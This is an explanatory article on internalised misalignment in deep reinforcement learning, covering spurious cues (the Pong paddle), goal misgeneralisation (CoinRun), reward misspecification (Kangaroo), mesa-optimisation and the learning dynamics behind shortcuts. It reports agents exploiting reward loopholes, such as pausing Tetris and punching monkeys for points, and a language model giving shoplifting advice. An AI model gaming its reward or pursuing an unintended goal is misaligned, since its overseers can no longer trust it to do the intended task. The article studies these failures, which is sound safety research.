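# Internalised misalignment in deep reinforcement learning: agents that learn a spurious concept instead of the intended goal

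## What it means for an agent to learn the wrong concept

Internalised misalignment occurs when a trained agent depends on something that correlated with reward during training but differs from what its designers intended. For example, the agent shown in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reaches the maximum score in the video game Pong, but it moves according to the position of the opponent's paddle, which the game's program keeps almost level with the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues hid the opponent and left the ball visible, and agents that had mastered the game fell to the level of random play.

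### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In Pong, the observation is a few recent frames of the screen, the useful actions are up and down, and reward comes from winning points. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones, so the quantity to maximise is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1 (Delfosse and colleagues used 0.99).

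A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It is written $\pi(s) = P(A = a \mid S = s)$ and gives the probability of each available action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning, a deep neural network computes these probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing many adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes the numbers so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody writes the rule down or can simply read it off the finished network.

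Many of the agents in this literature learn through an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains two parts together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state, and training uses that estimate to evaluate the actor's choices. Once training stops, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, and in a sense neither does the reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the finished system's actions come from its internal workings alone. If those workings learned the wrong concept, they remain wrong even if the reward function used in training was correct.

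The mistake can stay hidden because researchers usually test an agent on fresh situations produced the same way as the training ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also work on fresh pictures made the same way, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. Only when the researchers moved the shapes around did its accuracy fall to chance, which showed that it had learned location. Such a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution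 shift.

A concept is a property or relation that a decision depends on, such as shape or location. An agent's policy can depend on a more elaborate concept, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. A policy that uses a spurious concept can earn exactly the same reward throughout training as one that uses the intended concept, in which case the reward cannot favour either.

### A wrong target or a wrong cue

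An agent can learn the wrong concept in two ways. It may have a spurious target, meaning that it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, or it may use a spurious cue, meaning that it relies on an unintended source of information instead of the right one.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are then painted blue and other red objects are added to the maze, the agent might go reliably to the blue door or just as reliably to the red objects. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of learning a spurious target. In the platform game CoinRun, its agents ran skilfully to the end of the level even after the coin had been moved elsewhere.

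*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example of a spurious cue. A network learns to drive by copying recorded human driving, and the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which works very well on the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network relies on a signal that its own braking must first produce. As a result, the car drives badly rather than heading for a different destination.

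Cues like these are still a problem. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained a tool-using agent on factual questions that carried a formatting tag and needed web search, and on mathematics questions that needed running code. When they added the tag to a mathematics question, the agent used web search.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, such as when the correlation between the spurious concept and the intended goal breaks. If the agent stops behaving competently in new situations, the error is a capability failure.

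*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both outcomes in a single agent. The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent navigated well but followed that bot and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its recent rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck lost it less reward, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong bot produced a heavily negative one.

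The upside-down view also shows a limit of the test. The agent's performance collapsed, but this doesn't show that it was using a spurious cue, since a navigator may reasonably rely on its view being the right way up. A collapse suggests a spurious cue only if the change removed the suspect information without making the task harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) make the same point about altered Atari games, where a lower score might reflect only poor adaptation. They therefore focus on simplified versions, on which people do at least as well as before.

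The other half of the test raises a deeper worry, because any behaviour optimises some objective if the objective can be invented afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. By that standard, an agent stuck at the top of a map is competently pursuing the goal of being stuck, and the distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and simply failing disappears. Shah and colleagues block this in two ways. They require a non-trivial task on which the agent does nearly as well as possible after the shift. They also require that the agent still have the capabilities the intended goal calls for, meaning that a little further training would be enough to make it pursue that goal well. They call this account of capability provisional, and it leaves room for dispute about how much retraining counts as a little.

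Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions as an agent moves about. They compare two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

$P_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability of seeing that trajectory from something that pursues one of many possible rewards $R$. $P_{\text{device}}$ is its probability under a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that doesn't pursue any reward. The $w$ terms are prior weights, which measure how plausible each reward or rule was before the trajectory was observed. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward after the shift is low and $P_{\text{agent}}$ exceeds $P_{\text{device}}$ on average.

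In a test on a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal, a policy that walked to the goal's old position and ignored the new one had an estimated 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The estimate was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when off that route. Calculating this probability becomes intractable in large environments, and sensible prior weights over goals are hard to choose, so researchers working with real games mostly rely on observing the agent's behaviour.

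Some evidence suggests that such agents have goals in more than a figurative sense. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, one shape at a time, and then offered each agent a choice between two objects. Training had not specified which to choose. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object to some of its choices. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, which would not have been possible if the agents had chosen erratically.

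The Pong agent is better classed as learning a misleading cue than a different goal, though this is debatable. When the opponent was hidden, the agent could no longer play, and it did not pursue anything else. This can be explained by the agent using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. Delfosse and colleagues describe the agent as having a side-goal, which could be described as keeping level with the other paddle, but a second goal isn't needed to explain the result.

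### When the reward itself is wrong

In Pong and CoinRun, agents are rewarded for what the designers wanted them to do: win points and collect the coin. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the reward doesn't fully match the intended goal. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo tries to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But the game also gives points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent earns more by staying on the bottom floor and punching them than by going up to save the joey. Agents learned to stay there and fight, and one type averaged about 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, without completing the level.

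This is reward misspecification, in which the agent does exactly what the reward encourages and the fault lies in the reward. Shah and colleagues, adapting an earlier scheme, distinguish the designers' wishes, the blueprint they train with, and the behaviour that results. In Kangaroo the blueprint differs from the wishes, whereas in CoinRun the blueprint matches the wishes but the behaviour differs from the blueprint.

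An agent's score after a distribution shift usually shows whether the reward was misspecified or the agent misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues observe that a misspecified reward produces unintended behaviour that scores well, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The Kangaroo agent gets a high score from the monkeys, while the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and gets nothing. The remedies also differ. Delfosse and colleagues got their Kangaroo agents to complete the level by adding reward for progress towards the joey, but CoinRun's reward already matches the intended goal.

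Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong, because nobody knows exactly what the training feedback was. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The goal may have misgeneralised because training contained few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice outright, in which case the feedback was wrong.

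### No internal search required

Discussions of unintended goals often refer to mesa-optimisation, a term Hubinger and colleagues coined in 2019. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. The network's objective may then differ from the one used in training, and they call the problem of closing that gap the inner alignment problem.

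A policy can depend on a spurious concept without being a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Following a rule such as "move towards the other paddle" or "keep going right" requires no search. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour, without requiring the agent to represent it internally. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser, because that depends on the algorithm it runs, and different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Conversely, a mesa-optimiser might pursue the correct objective by objectionable means.

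### Where the names came from

The terminology is confusing partly because it comes from several fields. *Causal confusion* comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert. De Haan and colleagues, who also called it causal misidentification, used it for a policy that mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for the cause of that action. The sign of this is that extra information makes the policy worse. When they displayed the previous action on the screen in Pong, the policy predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. At least in its original use, the term refers to the spurious cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) extends it, on the grounds that the same confusion can also lead an agent to optimise for an incorrect goal, as in CoinRun.

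*Shortcut learning* is the broadest of the names. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to any decision rule that does well on tests resembling the training data but fails under a distribution shift. They connect it with unintended cue learning, an older idea in animal psychology, and give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. But their reinforcement learning examples include a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, which exploits a loophole in the reward. The term therefore covers both the Kangaroo and Pong cases.

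*Objective robustness failure* is a narrower term, which Evan Hubinger used in 2020. An early version of the CoinRun study adopted it for agents that remain capable under distribution shift but pursue the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues later switched to *goal misgeneralisation*, a name Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. Both names refer to the spurious target, not the spurious cue.

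Later usage of "goal misgeneralisation" has been looser. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of modified Atari games, equates it with shortcut learning in reinforcement learning and treats Pong as an example. But an agent that can no longer return the ball is hardly pursuing any goal competently. Internalised misalignment covers both spurious targets and spurious cues, and excludes cases where the reward was wrong from the start.

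## How training comes to favour a spurious concept

When two concepts earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns. This is called underdetermination. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so more such levels wouldn't have separated "collect the coin" from "run to the end". Which one the agent learns then depends on factors its designers may never have considered, such as how its network processes images or the random numbers used to initialise it.

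Chance alone can affect which concept an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. When later given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well.

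### Two conditions that are not enough

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if two conditions hold. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. There must also be a proxy, another objective that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

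Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so they don't determine whether an agent learns the proxy or the intended goal. A CoinRun agent, for example, could have learned to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

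One kind of variety in training can be necessary for this failure, while another helps to prevent it. Varied layouts and obstacles teach an agent to move skilfully, but if the coin is always at the end of the level, the agent can learn to head for the end instead of the coin. Adding even a few levels with the coin elsewhere separates the two and makes the error rarer.

A cue, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, is spurious if its correlation with the goal later breaks, whether or not the agent stays competent afterwards.

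### What the ambiguity proof establishes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument from underdetermination into a proof. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general.

Let $U$ be the objective used in training and $\tilde{U}$ some other objective. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions, or kinds of situation, available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the two objectives if

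$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde{U}}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } \mathcal{S},$$

where $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ is the set of policies that achieve the highest expected score on $U$ in situations of kind $\sigma$. The objectives diverge substantially if, in some other kind of situation, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if both statements are true, and training may produce any agent that is optimal for $U$ throughout $\mathcal{S}$, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal. One such agent pursues $\tilde{U}$ optimally everywhere. The two objectives have the same optimal policies in training, so this agent is also optimal for $U$ there, and training may produce it. In the situation where the objectives diverge, it still pursues $\tilde{U}$ skilfully and does very badly on $U$.

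An agent may understand its environment perfectly and still have the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's labels as feedback. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different labels when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

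The lemma assumes that training is indifferent between all the agents that are optimal in $\mathcal{S}$. Real training algorithms reach some solutions far more readily than others, but Friedl and colleagues count training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The lemma therefore limits what developers can guarantee from reward alone, and gives no estimate of how often agents will go wrong. Developers could avoid this limit by using an algorithm with a known bias towards the intended goal, or by training in situations where the objectives disagree.

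The lemma also requires the objectives to have exactly the same best policies in training. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is only almost level with the ball, so reward could in principle distinguish a policy that follows the paddle from one that follows the ball. The lemma therefore doesn't explain why an agent would rely on the paddle.

### Easier to learn, even if less reliable

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they are either simpler or provide denser feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. People eat every day and soon learn which foods are worth eating, but the effect on their number of descendants takes a lifetime to appear. This makes it plausible that dense feedback favours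 proxies, but their experiments do not vary feedback density while holding other factors fixed.

The evidence about simplicity is better and comes mostly from image classifiers. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes networks that could classify images by either a low-level cue or a more abstract one. When both were equally present, the networks favoured the low-level cue. This may be because they needed by far the most passes through the training data to learn the abstract symbols. When the researchers made the low-level cue unreliable, the networks used the abstract cue as well, which shows that they could learn it.

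A network can rely on an easily learned feature even if another feature is a better guide to the right answer. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They created artificial datasets with two features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut that they could amplify to make more available. They measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

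Networks preferred the shortcut when it was amplified enough. A shortcut that was 85% reliable and 64 times as strong as the core feature produced a clear bias, which was greater in networks with more layers. Visual size had a similar effect. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, a standard image network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger circle, even when the square's colour was more reliable.

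This may be relevant to Pong, where a paddle covers several times as many pixels as the ball. But these networks learned from labelled examples, and an agent learning from reward might respond differently to size.

### When the wrong cue is the cleaner signal

The opponent's paddle may also be a cleaner signal than the ball, which flickers and is sometimes missing from the screen. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

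Suppose a program must estimate the ball's height $b$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It has two readings. The ball reading $x$ equals $b$ 90% of the time and 0 the rest of the time, when the ball is invisible. The opponent reading $o$ equals $b$ plus independent noise with variance 0.02, so its correlation with $b$ is 0.99. The program estimates the height as $w_x x + w_o o$ and chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error. These weights satisfy

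$$0.9\,w_x + 0.9\,w_o = 0.9, \qquad 0.9\,w_x + 1.02\,w_o = 1.$$

Subtracting the left equation from the right one gives $0.12\,w_o = 0.1$. The opponent therefore gets a weight of 0.83 and the ball only 0.17.

| Rule | Error in training | Error with the opponent frozen at height 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weights | 0.017 | 0.725 |
| Ball only | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Least squares finds the weighted sum that best fits the training data, so anyone comparing training errors would choose its rule over the ball-only rule. The problem appears only when the opponent stops moving.

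A more flexible program could do better by using the ball whenever it is visible and the opponent only when it isn't. This would reduce the training error to about 0.002, and freezing the opponent would raise the error only to 0.10. A deep network could represent this rule, but once the training error is down to 0.017, learning the rule would reduce it only slightly further.

### Features learned early can block others

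How fast a network learns a concept also affects whether training favours it. For very wide networks, neural tangent kernel theory treats training as separate progress in many directions, each a pattern of outputs across the training examples. The error in direction $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the direction's eigenvalue, which depends on the network and the data. The network therefore learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster.

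The Pong illustration works similarly. Suppose the ball is now always visible, so the best rule uses the ball alone. If training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them gradually, it quickly increases them together (eigenvalue 2.01) but very slowly moves weight from the opponent to the ball (eigenvalue 0.01). Both weights soon reach about 0.5, where the error is only 0.005. Shifting the opponent's weight to the ball takes about 200 times as long. If training stops before then and the opponent freezes at 0, the error rises to about 0.25.

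Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that shortcuts have large eigenvalues when most training examples share them. In one of their datasets, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of images of digits from 0 to 4, but only 5% of images of higher digits. The parts of the network's output with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch.

Common features can also keep more influence once training is complete. Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples whose centres lie at right angles to one another. The weight on the feature associated with cluster $k$ has size

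$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. For instance, if $m_k = 1$ and $V = 0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, while one with 5% gets 0.09. If $V$ is zero, $\pi_k$ cancels out and the rare feature counts as much as the common one.

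In Lim and colleagues' analysis, the shortcut's influence is part of the best linear fit, as it was for the opponent's paddle. Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias may not conflict with this, because they measured reliance beyond that of the best classifier for the training data, and their proof assumes that the variance is small.

Learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that had been altered so that light intensity indicated the animal. The network failed to learn whiskers and other distinguishing details, although the pictures still contained them.

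Training can favour a spurious concept because a classifier learns most from examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. A common loss function for a two-class task is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided ($m = 0$) but only about 0.007 when it is confident in the right answer ($m = 5$). Once one feature has made the network confident in the right answer for an example, the network learns almost nothing about other features from that example.

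Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave this a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that strengthening $i$ weakens the response to $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if training couples them, assuming a two-class task and a network wide enough to behave almost linearly. In a simple demonstration with points on a plane, a slight shift that made two classes separable by a straight line was enough for the network to rely on horizontal position and ignore vertical position. Training for longer did not change this, and nor did several standard remedies for overfitting.

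The proof does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which uses a different loss. But a similar effect is plausible in Proximal Policy Optimization, which adjusts the actor according to how far the outcome differs from the critic's estimate. Once an agent reliably reaches the coin by running right, and the critic has learned to expect this, the difference is small, so the agent gets little training to look for the coin.

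### Early goals that persist

Brown and Young's maze agents, which learned from reward, provide more direct evidence. The mazes were 8-by-8 grids, and the goals were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1. Agents trained on one goal for three million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for another three million. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward. Brown and Young studied 298 agents from 190 training pipelines (sequences of training tasks).

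For the two-object tests, the researchers added a colour and two shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair served as a test environment that every agent attempted 100 times. The researchers then fitted preference scores to each agent's choices, modelling the probability of choosing object A over object B as $\sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Excluding near-ties, the scores' exact accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting was 89.73%.

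Goals learned early in training persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still tended to pursue blue objects and diamonds, even though neither was rewarded in the second stage.

Learning an early goal could also block learning about a later one. If an agent had already trained on a red object of another shape, training it on red crosses strengthened its preference for red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than it would have been without the earlier training. Going to red objects already worked, so the agent had less to gain from learning about the new shape. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change the agent's preferences.

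### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training pipeline, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, with a simple model that has ten. The model goes through the same sequence of goals as the agent:

1. A list $\phi$ of ten numbers describes each object, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 for everything else.
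2. The model gives the object a value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. Here $w$ contains the ten adjustable numbers, and $S$ is a table that controls how quickly the model learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects another.
3. The value determines behaviour. The model reaches a goal on its own in the maze with probability $p = \sigma(v)$. If there are two objects, it reaches A first with probability $e^{v_A}/(e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1)$, where the 1 accounts for reaching neither.
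4. Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase the objective $J = p + \tau h(p)$, where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, to an extent set by $\tau$, because real agents don't always succeed.
5. If the pipeline has a second stage, the model starts it with the $w$ it had at the end of the first. The final $w$ gives the predicted preferences.

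The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and one starting value for $w$ so that the model's predictions matched the agents' choices as closely as possible. These 57 numbers are the same for all 298 agents.

When there is no distractor, $J$ reaches its maximum at $v = 1/\tau$. Each stage therefore changes $w$ only as much as it needs to give the current goal that value:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

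The numerator is the gap between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. If earlier training has made the gap small, the model learns little.

Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, that every value starts at 0, and that $1/\tau = 1$. Training first on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" values of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training on it adds the missing 0.5, split equally, so "red" rises to 0.75 and "cross" gets only 0.25. Without the first stage, "cross" would have got 0.5. The second stage leaves "diamond" at 0.5. The model would now choose a red diamond, worth 1.25, over the red cross it was just trained on, worth 1.

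The fitted model predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of comparisons that were not near-ties. Its accuracy was 79.03% on a measure that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them, because the model's average prediction loss was almost the same on pipelines left out of the fitting (0.153) as when it was fitted to all the data (0.151). Treating all outcomes as equally likely gives a loss of 0.368.

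A version of the model that used only the most recent goal was 77.28% accurate on the first measure, which confirms that earlier training matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages was 87.10% accurate, almost as accurate as the full model. Order can matter a lot for particular agents, but it explains little of the overall variation in these experiments.

### Why some agents follow shape and others colour

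Brown and Young found that their agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. They connect this to earlier work on image networks, including Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), in which the network's choices depended clearly on shape and much less on colour. But Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, following colour rather than shape. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) also found that colour was by far the preferred cue for three types of network on a dataset of simple shapes.

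Part of the explanation may be how a network receives colour. A digital image usually consists of red, green and blue channels, each a grid of numbers. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that their agents' apparent preferences came from whichever channel each agent happened to learn to use.

Suppose an agent must choose between a green line and a yellow gem on a black background. If it relies on the red channel, it can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If it relies on the green channel, it can detect both objects, and it may go to the line because the line looks just like the training goal in that channel. It would then appear to prefer shape.

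To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each line. These preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so the choice of colour channel seems important but doesn't explain everything. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

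The original maze also made the gem easier to see. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this hid the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line after the researchers redrew the objects to remove this difference.

The comparison also depends on which shapes and colours the agents encounter. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the diagonal entries of $SS^T$ measure how strongly each feature influences generalisation. Crosses score 8.9, and pluses and rings both score about 6.1, but diamonds score only 3.5, less than blue (4.8) or red (4.5). Black scores 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. In line with these scores, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained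 on red diamonds strongly preferred red. A result from yellow lines and gems therefore need not conflict with an average over four other shapes and three other colours.

The networks also differed, with Langosco and colleagues using the IMPALA design and Brown and Young using a standard network with three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images. Brown and Young tested only one design, so their results cannot show how much the network contributed to the preference for shape.

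They also trained each agent with only one random seed. A different seed might have produced different preferences, so their average across many pipelines is more reliable than their result for any individual agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Exactly one both navigated very well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and anyone who had trained only a few agents would probably have missed it.

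## Agents that pursue the wrong target: CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments on goal misgeneralisation using Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and their only input was the pixels of the current frame. The researchers then changed the levels in one respect and ran the agents without further training.

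### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random accessible place, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the right-hand end.

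Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the end and some with it in a random place. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often than when none did, and higher percentages reduced the misses further.

Adding more levels of the original kind doesn't have this effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents still ran to the end. But when the coin's position varied within the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere.

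An agent that runs to the end will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this estimate, which suggests that the coin attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible, but their agents' average reward hardly changed, so those agents seem to have collected coins only by accident. Both results could be right, because the two groups' agents differed in several ways.

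Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*, a script that alternated randomly between moving right and two rightward diagonal moves. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 59.13% for a trained agent. They suggest that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, they saw the agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their scoring differs from Langosco and colleagues', so the percentages can't resolve the disagreement over the invisible coin.

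Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, investigated whether a CoinRun agent notices the coin at all by letting it ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain. The agent rarely asked near the coin, although an agent that noticed a coin in an unusual place might be expected to ask for help there. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after running past the coin.

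They then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image, and the other received only the output of the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. The first called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to call it near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the layer contained little or no information about the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a controller might fail to use information that the layer does contain. Earlier layers may also contain more information about the coin.

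If the network doesn't register the coin, it is misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin. It is also less clear that this is goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, because an agent that first has to learn to detect coins might need more than the little further training their definition allows. The 2% result doesn't settle whether it would, because those agents encountered randomly placed coins throughout their training. Langosco and colleagues' definition has no requirement about further training.

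### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

"Reaching the end of the level" could mean several things, such as moving right or getting to the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts of their CoinRun agent had learned different versions of this goal.

They first compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An importance map of the critic also highlighted the end wall.

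If the actor had learned the same proxy, it would stop at the wall or return to it. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. In one typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor still moved right.

The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, but training adjusts them for different tasks. The critic predicts reward, and being near the end wall is a very good sign that reward is coming. The actor chooses actions that lead to reward, and moving right works throughout the level. Training levels ended as soon as the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no experience beyond the wall. This probably explains how the two proxies could coexist without conflicting during training.

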